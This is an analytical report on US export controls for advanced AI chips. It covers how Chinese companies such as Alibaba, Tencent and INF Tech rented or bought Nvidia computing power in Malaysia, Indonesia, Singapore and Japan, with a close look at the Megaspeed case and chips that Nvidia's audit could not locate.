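# Why Chinese firms keep offshore computing deals quiet, and what that hides from governments

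## Renting American AI chips outside China: what was allowed, and when

Offshore compute is computing power on AI chips located outside China that a Chinese company rents or has someone run for it. The United States restricts the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. For years it was far more relaxed about selling them to data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan, and an engineer in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia over a network. This is usually called remote access. Chinese AI companies have relied on it heavily. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, wrote that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. They seldom publicised this, although US law allowed it for most of the period.

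Whether a deal was lawful depends on its date and who bought the chips. The buyer is often the operator, the company that runs the data centre and sells computing power to customers. The end user is the organisation that uses the chips, whoever signed the contract.

### Why developers need the chips, and what the US restricted

To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of data through it and adjusts it repeatedly. The amount of calculation is related closely enough to the quality of the resulting model that US officials use it as a gauge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second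 would need nearly 1,600 years to reach that total. Ten thousand such chips would need about two months if they ran constantly, and longer in practice because chips sit idle some of the time. Developers therefore want thousands of fast chips wired together (a cluster), and a developer with slower chips needs more of them, more electricity and more time.

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued controls that required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. The aim, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, was to limit China's access to technologies that would support military modernisation. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.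 The chip in the example above has a TPP of 16,000 when working on 8-bit numbers. Until January 2026 BIS presumed it would refuse licences for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved chips with a TPP under 21,000 to case-by-case review, subject to a limit on memory speed and other conditions. The change gave Nvidia's H200 a chance of approval but did not apply to Blackwell, the newer and faster generation that Chinese developers most wanted.

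These rules cover goods, and they require a licence when somebody exports a controlled item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user or a new use inside a country. Renting fits none of these easily, since the chip stays in its rack and the operator keeps it. BIS held in an advisory opinion of January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). By the same logic, BIS did not count a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export, provided that the foreigner could not download the software.

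Members of Congress evidently read the law the same way. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. By May 2026, the House had passed a revised version. According to Tan, the bill would redefine exports to include remote access. That change would be unnecessary if the existing definition already covered it.

BIS could have attached conditions to its chip licences restricting whom a foreign data centre might serve, but Tan notes that it had not historically done so. That option did not exist where chips needed no licence, as in Malaysia for most of these years.

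### Four arrangements

The simplest way to get offshore compute is to rent it by the hour. For example, a start-up in Hangzhou could open an account with a cloud company and rent sixty chips in a Frankfurt data centre for a weekend. The cloud company already owns the chips and can rent them to another customer on Monday.

A company training a large model will want to reserve a whole cluster, sometimes before the operator has bought the hardware. One example is Tencent's $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. BIS's old opinions did not distinguish between rentals by length. But many export rules depend on what the seller knows when the goods ship, so an operator that orders thousands of chips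 for one known customer is in a different position from one that rents out spare machines.

Buying through an overseas subsidiary differs from renting because the Chinese group owns the machines and somebody exports a controlled item to a customer. If a Malaysian company owned by Alibaba ordered Blackwell servers and installed them near Kuala Lumpur, for example, the legal question would be whether that customer counts as Malaysian or Chinese.

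Smuggling moves the chips into China. For example, a trader in Singapore might order servers, name a local firm as the end user, and then fly the servers to Shenzhen. Export officials call this diversion, which means moving controlled chips to a place or user that the rules do not allow. Their standard remedy is the end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are in the place and put to the use that the buyer stated. A check can catch the Singapore trader because the servers will be missing. It is much less effective against rentals, because the servers are where they should be and an inspector cannot tell by looking at them who has logged in.

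Chinese customers could also rent from US cloud companies, in data centres abroad or, on the same reading of the law, in the United States itself. BIS had even less power over rentals inside the United States, because selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even when the buyer has a foreign parent. Juro Osawa and Aaron Holmes of The Information reported in 2024 that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were both offering Chinese companies Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, as were many smaller clouds based in the US, Europe and Asia. The 2024 report does not show what either company offered in 2026. Tan thought that Chinese firms probably did rent inside the United States but that this was poorly documented, and suspected that they preferred third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

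### From the headquarters test to the Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, published in October 2023, updated the previous year's controls and included a headquarters test, in force from 17 November 2023. Exporters now needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) was headquartered there, wherever the buyer was located. The test applied to a group of countries under US arms embargo, plus Macau, but China was the one that mattered for AI. BIS also required licences for shipments to any customer in some 45 countries, including most of the Middle East but not Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia.

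From that date, Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to receive the chips, but a Malaysian-owned operator could receive them without one and rent them to Alibaba, by the hour or as whole clusters.

The Biden administration tried to change this in its last days. On 15 January 2025, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with an exemption for close allies, a presumption of approval for a large middle group, and a presumption of denial for China and others (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it.

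The Diffusion Rule also affected renting indirectly. It put controls on the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies about renting out computing power to help train such a model for a customer headquartered outside a list of favoured countries. A company that did so ran a substantial risk that the weights would end up abroad without a licence and that it would have aided the violation. The warning did not ban renting, and it did not apply to smaller models or to models whose developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

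On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) records that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the agency, had told enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS promised a formal rescission and a replacement, but neither came for eighteen months.

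The same day, BIS issued its own warning about renting in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A supplier might need a licence to provide chips to a data centre that would train models for Chinese-headquartered customers, if the supplier knew that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Suppliers could not avoid this duty by choosing not to find out. Ordinary commercial rentals remained lawful, but BIS said that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule. Nobody may send controlled goods to organisations on this US list without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. An operator that depends on buying American chips could hardly survive a listing.

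Until 30 September 2025, a listing applied only to the organisation named. BIS then extended it to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, BIS suspended the extension until 10 November 2026.

### Could a Chinese subsidiary buy Blackwell chips?

In 2023 BIS placed the headquarters test in a section of its rules on end users. The Diffusion Rule moved the test, for the most powerful class of chips, into a different section, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and apparently few people had considered whether the test would still apply to those chips.

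For a year BIS did not say whether its November 2023 license requirement still applied. On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo from outside the administration, "The floodgates have quietly opened", began to circulate in Washington. It argued that Chinese companies could now lawfully buy the best American chips in most countries. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS replied with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that the requirement had never lapsed and that the enforcement pause covered only buyers without a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent.

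That did not settle what the law had been in the meantime. Mackenzie Hawkins of Bloomberg reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that the administration was divided in the first week of June. A BIS official told Bloomberg that the loophole had never existed and that anyone who had shipped without a licence had broken the law. Other officials, and some export-control practitioners, believed that such sales had been legal from May 2025 until that Sunday. The memo also included the claim, without evidence, that BIS had confirmed the loophole to a company in a written advisory opinion that spring. The BIS official called this false but, when asked about other written communications, said the agency was still reviewing its records.

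BIS has the better argument on the text. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 expressly kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers located outside China, which would be odd if those buyers needed no licence. A defender of the loophole could answer that a policy for judging applications does not by itself oblige anyone to apply. By BIS's account, though, the Diffusion Rule had moved the test only for the most powerful class of chips, so the rival reading strangely implies that not enforcing the rule lifted the licence requirement on those chips for Chinese subsidiaries while the weaker class stayed under control.

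BIS looks much worse on fair notice. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office dated 12 May, partly supports both sides. GAO found that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, so the licence requirement had never been repealed. It also found that Commerce was operating as though it had already rescinded the rule, so that its obligations "no longer function in practice". An exporter who read that sentence could reasonably have concluded that no licence was necessary. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes industry-wide confusion and possible inadvertent violations.

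Any opening was for the companies that assemble chips into servers. Nobody argued that Nvidia and its rival AMD could ship directly, because separate US controls cover their own sales to Chinese customers anywhere in the world. But buyers normally get the chips in finished servers from other manufacturers, and the disputed reading applied to those servers. On 17 June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covered servers as well as bare chips.

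Nobody has shown how many Blackwell servers Chinese subsidiaries bought that year. Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sale took place, and that some firms had kept applying for licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, as if the old rule still applied. Nvidia dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and said that its partners had never acted on it, but one would expect that denial whether or not it was true. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) repeats a *South China Morning Post* estimate that the number of chips was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but the estimate comes from one unnamed source and needs better support. Tom's Hardware suggested that such buying could explain a 366% jump in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. Purchases by Malaysian and American operators could also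 explain the jump, and some of those operators were building to rent to Chinese customers, which was lawful.

The guidance of 31 May allowed genuine operators of existing data centres to keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice, provided they otherwise followed the rules.

### The position in October 2026

| From | Renting by the hour | Reserving a cluster | Buying through a subsidiary abroad | Smuggling into China |
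|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Lawful | Lawful | No licence duty based on the buyer's headquarters | Unlawful |
| 17 November 2023 | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful without a licence | Unlawful |
| January 2025 (Diffusion Rule) | Lawful, with a warning about training the largest closed models | The same | Unlawful without a licence | Unlawful |
| 13 May 2025 (non-enforcement) | Lawful, unless the supplier knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use | The same | Disputed | Unlawful |
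| 31 May 2026 to October 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unlawful without a licence; earlier purchases still disputed | Unlawful |

In October 2026, a server maker needed a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse, to sell a single Blackwell server to Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary, but an independent operator in Malaysia could buy ten thousand Blackwell chips and rent them all to Alibaba, because the restriction depended on who owned the machines. BIS targeted this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which required a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The lawfulness of the older rentals is now somewhat open to dispute too, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points to "contestable" assertions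 in the new rule about the legal status of earlier deployments.

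## Two smaller renters: data flown to Malaysia and servers in Indonesia

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described two rentals in detail. In the first, a Chinese AI developer it did not name trained a model in a Malaysian data centre on data its engineers had flown in from Beijing. In the second, a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Both rentals were small compared with Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan. Renting was generally lawful at the time, yet the parties to the Malaysian deal took steps to avoid notice, while INF Tech signed its own contract.

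### Sixty hard drives

In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with fifteen hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, according to the Journal's original report, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). Such servers usually contain eight Nvidia chips each, so the company was probably renting about 2,400 chips. The engineers loaded spreadsheets, images and video clips from the drives onto the servers. By mid-June they were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

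Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* put the data at 4.8 petabytes, but this looks like a misreading. Huang and Lin wrote that the drives contained 80 terabytes, which is about 1.3 terabytes per drive, an ordinary amount. Tom's Hardware read 80 terabytes as the amount on each drive and multiplied it by sixty, but no hard disk on sale at the time could hold that much.

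People involved told the Journal that the engineers flew because sending so much data over the internet could take months. At a steady gigabit per second, 4.8 petabytes would take more than a year to send, but 80 terabytes would take only about a week. The smaller figure therefore fits the explanation only if the connection out of China was much slower. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take two and a half months, which is plausible. Tom's Hardware added that an online transfer might have attracted attention, but the Journal reported no such motive.

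Before they left, the engineers spent more than eight weeks refining the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data was abroad. In 2024 they had carried their drives in one suitcase, but this time they split them among four so that Malaysian customs officers would not become suspicious. Customs had no obvious reason to object, since the drives held data and the American rules concern chips. The engineers may have only wanted to avoid questions about whose data it was and where it was going.

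### A new company in Kuala Lumpur

The developer had first used the same data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year the data centre asked it to work through a Malaysian company instead. Nvidia and the firms that sell its servers had begun to audit end users more strictly, and both sides thought a Malaysian company might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur. According to the registry document that Huang and Lin cite, it had three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

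The suppliers' audits explain the switch better than Singapore's tougher line on exports of AI hardware, which was the reason Tom's Hardware gave. The tougher line may have contributed, but the only Singaporean action that Huang and Lin describe came after the data centre's request. In February 2025, the authorities accused three people of lying about the final destination of Nvidia servers.

The switch changed nothing under the US export rules, because the headquarters test did not apply to renting and the ultimate parent was presumably still Chinese. It could only change what an auditor would see in the data centre's records. A Malaysian company with Malaysian directors would give an auditor less reason to ask further questions than the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm would.

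The operator knew who the developer was and had proposed the arrangement, and together they hid the developer from the operator's suppliers. The operator had an obvious interest in this, because it needed to keep buying servers and a nervous supplier can refuse a lawful sale. The developer probably just wanted to keep its servers.

Most of what the two companies did appears to have been lawful. The rental was legal under BIS's interpretation of the rules at the time. Taking the finished model home was probably legal too, because the model was almost certainly too small for the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on weights. Even if each of the 2,400 chips performed 2,000 trillion operations a second, they would have had to run constantly for about eight months to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the engineers were home in little more than three. Foreign firms often appoint local directors,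 and using four suitcases is not illegal. Lying to an auditor or a customs officer could have been an offence, but Huang and Lin did not report that anybody had lied.

Within a week of the Journal's report, Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story published by Fortune. Neither the ministry nor the US Commerce Department had answered the Journal's questions before publication. Nvidia replied with a general statement that American security benefits when the world's cloud services run on American infrastructure. The developer and the data centre remain anonymous, so neither has a public reply on record.

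Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that officials had been "consistently concerned" about Chinese companies using American chips remotely. Washington knew about the practice in general, but this case came out because people involved in it talked to reporters, who could then check the corporate registry. Anyone who searched the registry without a tip would have found an ordinary-looking Malaysian company.

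The same report gives two shorter examples from Malaysia. In one, a Beijing technology firm took over the lease of 200 AI servers that a data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. In the other, an investment fund lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to rent to them. Adam Ooi, who put $5 million into the fund in January 2025, said its managers had persuaded him "that we should move fast before the rules tighten up".

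### Blackwell racks in Jakarta

INF Tech's deal also began with the customer. The Journal reported in November 2025 how the company, which develops AI for finance and health, got to use some of Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat agreed to buy them only after Aivres had found it a client, INF Tech. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304, and that the racks were in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

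Some later accounts wrongly said the hardware went to China. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* placed the installed racks on "Chinese shores", and Asia Times wrote in September 2026 that the Journal had found servers diverted into China. These mistakes are serious because they present a rental as smuggling.

Aivres negotiated the sale in mid-2024, according to *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole*, a ZeroHedge blog post that quotes the Journal's article at length. The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment both came later, so the parties cannot have designed the deal around either. The sale needed no licence in mid-2024, and by October 2025 BIS was not enforcing the rule that would have required one. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal as long as INF Tech did not use the chips to help China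 with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

Kendler told the Journal, as PC Gamer reports, that the Diffusion Rule would have given the government a chance to examine the customer as well as the exporter. Her claim is more convincing than Tom's Hardware's view that the rule would have stopped the sale. BIS would have presumed approval for Indonesia, so officials would have learned about INF Tech but might well have let the sale through.

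### What each company knew

Aivres knew the most, since it found the customer and sold the servers, but it did not respond to the Journal. It also had the most reason to be discreet. Until 2023 it was called Inspur Systems and was the American arm of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023, alleging work on Chinese military supercomputers. The California company changed its name about two months later, according to Law in Action's *The Cat-and-Mouse Game*, which excerpts a Journal article. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech*, found that it kept the same offices and staff. Asia Times reports that Aivres's Chinese parent, Inspur Electronic, mentioned it in a 2023 interim report but left it out of that year's annual report.

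The listing did not prevent Nvidia from supplying Aivres. BIS added six more Inspur companies to the Entity List in March 2025, but not Aivres. Asia Times says Inspur owned only 33% of Aivres, below the 50% threshold in BIS's short-lived ownership rule. But Law in Action's excerpt shows Inspur Electronic owning all of Aivres, and Inspur Group owning a third of Inspur Electronic. Aivres's location probably mattered more than these percentages. Nvidia delivered the chips to an American company inside the United States, which is not an export, and the restrictions on Inspur did not cover an American affiliate that BIS had not named.

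This does not settle whether Aivres itself complied with the law. US law also forbids any company to buy restricted American technology on behalf of a listed one, according to Eastern Mirror, so the answer depends largely on whom Aivres was buying for. Four officials told the New York Times in 2026 that the federal government had begun looking into Aivres's business, though it was unclear how far the inquiry had got. By the newspaper's count, Aivres exported more than $3 billion worth of Blackwell computers to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. Indosat's order would be about a thirtieth of that. In November 2026 Aivres still held Nvidia's highest partner status, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), a summary of a CBS News investigation.

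Nvidia told the Journal that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products. Those partners presumably include Aivres, but this is not evidence that Nvidia knew about INF Tech. In the rest of its statement, Nvidia attacked the Biden administration's export controls and praised President Trump's approach. Nvidia's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals* presented the company's work with Indosat as a benefit to Indonesians. It promoted a national AI centre with Blackwell chips and quoted Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, on making Indonesians "creators and innovators". It is unclear whether INF Tech's racks had anything to do with that centre.

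Indosat must have known that its main customer for the racks was Chinese, because it waited for that customer before buying them. When the Journal asked Sinha whether Chinese customers had approached the company, he answered that it worked with multinationals and that American and Chinese customers went through the same regulation. "If it clears all the regulations, we support it," he said. In the published replies, he neither denied having Chinese customers nor named INF Tech.

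INF Tech told the Journal that it did no research with military applications and complied with US export controls. It planned to use the chips for financial models and scientific research such as drug discovery. If this is true, it met the condition that the lawyers had set, but the only public evidence is the company's own statement. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. According to Tom's Hardware, representatives of the university took part in the negotiations, although only INF Tech signed. Fudan may have hoped to use the chips too, or Qi may have just brought colleagues along. The accounts don't show which. Neither Fudan nor INF Tech was on the Entity List.

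Unlike the developer in Malaysia, INF Tech does not seem to have used an intermediary or set up a local company to sign for it. Indosat and Aivres both knew who the customer was. The US government may not have known, but nobody was required to tell it, because in practice the deal needed no licence application. The companies could keep the deal quiet by not announcing it. The most elaborate step that could be called concealment was a change of name, and it concerned the seller's Chinese parent.

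The public learned of the deal from the Journal, which traced the chips from Nvidia to the building in Jakarta and relied partly on unnamed sources for its account of the negotiations. The publicity did Indosat no obvious harm. MLex's *Indonesia backs Southeast Asia's largest AI factory project* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Indonesian government backed a plan by Indosat, Ooredoo, Nokia and Nvidia for what it called Southeast Asia's largest AI computing facility.

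## Alibaba, its Singapore company Apex, and Megaspeed

Alibaba's arrangement with Megaspeed, an operator in Singapore, was much larger than both rentals the Journal described in 2025. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, nearly sixty times as many as INF Tech had in Jakarta, and rented many of them to Alibaba. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether some of the chips went on to China. Nobody has publicly proved that any did, but parts of Megaspeed's story are hard to explain if it only rented out computers.

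### Two groups of companies and a contract

Alibaba's side of the deal is easy to trace. It owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company set up in July 2023. The ownership chain passes through the Cayman Islands, where Alibaba's listed holding company is registered. This doesn't affect the US headquarters test, because Alibaba is headquartered in Hangzhou. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, report that Apex's registered address is a Singapore building that Alibaba leases with its shopping business, Lazada. Apex's filings name Alibaba as its parent and give its purpose as "providing procurement activities", according to Culper Research (2026), a US firm that was betting against Nvidia's shares when it published its report.

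Megaspeed's ownership is much less clear, though Alibaba does not appear to own any part of it. Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split it off in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) traced Megaspeed's ownership to a shell company belonging to James Tan, a Singaporean director based in Shanghai. At the shell company's address, reporters found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. By November 2026 the owner was a Singapore company called Swiftdata, which may be the same shell company. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that analyses trade and corporate records, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

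Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in early 2024 to import the chips. At the address listed for Speedmatrix on the shipping records, the Times found a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign over the door.

Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, according to Singapore records obtained by Bloomberg and described in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Megaspeed rent computing power to Alibaba. Apex paid in advance, and Megaspeed forwarded money to Speedmatrix, which bought servers and put them in data centres run by other companies. Most of the servers came from Aivres, the Californian company that also supplied INF Tech's racks.

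People who spoke to the New York Times for a later article said Alibaba and its customers could then use the chips remotely. Five of them said Speedmatrix ran chips for Alibaba at a data centre that the conglomerate YTL built in Johor, in southern Malaysia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*).

### Alibaba's deposits

On 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix gave Apex a charge over some of its assets, which is a claim the holder can enforce if the company breaks its side of a deal. Cheong and Liang found that the charge covered specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights, and that it was still active on 11 November 2026. Culper had described it as a pledge of Speedmatrix's entire business, while Bloomberg described the collateral as shares in Speedmatrix. Megaspeed may have pledged the shares separately, but Cheong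 and Liang's description is the most specific and probably the safest to rely on.

On the same day, Apex paid Megaspeed an advance of up to nearly $474 million, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. The person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit and said such deposits were standard for "neoclouds", young cloud companies that wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. That is believable, since Indosat also waited for INF Tech before buying anything. A customer that had paid hundreds of millions of dollars to a company with almost no history would also naturally want a claim on the equipment.

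Culper found in Megaspeed's accounts that the company's balance sheet grew from $33 million at the end of 2023 to $3.0 billion a year later. Nearly all of the growth came from $2.9 billion in "refundable deposits received" from an unnamed source, and Megaspeed had forwarded about the same amount to its subsidiaries. As of 31 March 2025, Apex reported $4.1 billion in prepayments and $4.2 billion in loans owed to Alibaba.

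Culper concluded that Alibaba had secretly financed Megaspeed through apparent shell companies. Culper stood to profit if investors believed this, so it had an incentive to interpret the filings as unfavorably as possible. Reporters have since confirmed the charge and the scale of the payments. The word "secretly" is more doubtful, because Culper found most of this in filings that anybody could buy.

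Reuters later reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, with a combined value of $13.3 billion. AsiaOne carried the story as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. According to Reuters' list of the largest entries, published as The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the total mixes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is not the amount Megaspeed spent. About $300 million of it comes from agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian companies.

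These are the entries that matter most for the link with Alibaba, with the price per unit worked out from Reuters' figures:

| Parties | What the entry covers | Amount | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex and Megaspeed, March 2025 | 615 systems | $2.12 billion | $3.45 million |
| Apex and Megaspeed, March 2025 | 440 Blackwell systems | $1.52 billion | $3.45 million |
| Apex and Megaspeed | 2,248 systems | $445 million | $0.20 million |
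| Speedmatrix and Aivres | 2,248 servers with H200 chips | $547 million | $0.24 million |
| Apex and Megaspeed, delivery due by 28 February 2026 | 44,820 petaflops of computing power | $1.1 billion | n/a |
| Speedmatrix and Aivres, July 2025 | 249 GB300 Blackwell systems | $804 million | $3.23 million |

The first row is a refundable deposit. Reuters calls the second an order in one article and a deposit in the other. A deposit is normally a fraction of the price, but Apex appears to have agreed to put up roughly the full cost of the machines. Its deposit comes to $3.45 million per system, and INF Tech's racks cost about $3.1 million each.

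Apex may not have paid the full amount. If most of Megaspeed's $2.9 billion at the end of 2024 came from Apex, and Apex also paid both of the March 2025 sums, the total would exceed $6 billion. But Apex had prepaid only $4.1 billion to all its suppliers by the end of that month. Either some of the money moved later or not at all, or the March entries partly restate earlier deposits.

The quantities are even stronger evidence than the prices. Apex contracted for 2,248 systems, and Speedmatrix bought the same number of H200 servers from Aivres. Apex also contracted for 44,820 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That equals the capacity of 249 racks of 72 Blackwell chips, with each rack rated at 180 petaflops for 16-bit numbers, and Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 systems from Aivres in July 2025.

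Nearly all of that order very likely reached Malaysia. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The 249 racks would hold 17,928 chips, and the price per chip in the import records matches the July order to within a few dollars of rounding. Megaspeed therefore very likely bought these machines for Alibaba.

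Reuters could not establish which transactions the parties completed, who ultimately used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the export licences that a deal might have needed. The documents do not identify the end users or show whether Chinese firms used the chips remotely, and they contain no sign of hardware reaching China. The evidence for remote use by Alibaba comes from people who spoke to reporters.

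### The missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion up to November 2025, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia audited the company late that year at the US government's request. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000.

The phrase "could not find" may be misleading. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. Stanciuc, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. Both statements could be true if Nvidia was checking against that list, because it would have found every chip it knew about without knowing to look for the rest. Nvidia can lose track of chips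 that reach operators through server makers. The GB300 chips that arrived in November could account for about a third of the undercount.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had counted. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, while its chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the stronger claim that it had "counted every one". Nvidia told Washington that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

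An operator can have an innocent reason to keep chips in a warehouse, and Megaspeed may simply have bought servers faster than data centres could be built to house them. Grunewald estimates that $2.5 billion worth of servers in a separate Thai case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. On that basis, Megaspeed's imports would have needed about 190 megawatts. Megaspeed had 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site run by Bridge Data Centres and smaller leases elsewhere, and in May 2025 it agreed to lease another 96 megawatts from YTL.

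Even so, chips lose value quickly, and a customer that had paid for most of them in advance would not want to leave tens of thousands in boxes for long. The import gap justified an investigation, but it cannot show where the chips went, because import records do not track chips beyond the port and Nvidia has not published its count.

### Inspections from 2024 to 2025

The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gave an official chronology in a joint statement dated 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then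 took the lead in what became a criminal investigation.

Press accounts describe an inspection in 2024, which was probably separate from the June 2025 check. The New York Times reported that a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Tom's Hardware dates the same visit to "late 2024". The June 2025 check involved Singaporean officers, so it almost certainly took place in Singapore, where Megaspeed had an office. A Times reporter later found two employees there. The joint statement leaves out the Malaysian visit, perhaps because the visit was less formal or because the departments did not want to discuss what the official saw.

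The boxes worried officials because a smuggler can show an inspector a stack of new servers and then ship them elsewhere. Three people familiar with the visit told the Times that officials suspected some of the chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. After the visit, they passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. Speedmatrix kept importing, and between June 2024 and June 2025 it received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion. The Times reported that deliveries of advanced chips had stalled by late July 2025. The GB300 chips followed in November, however, and trade records cited by Culper Research show imports through January 2026.

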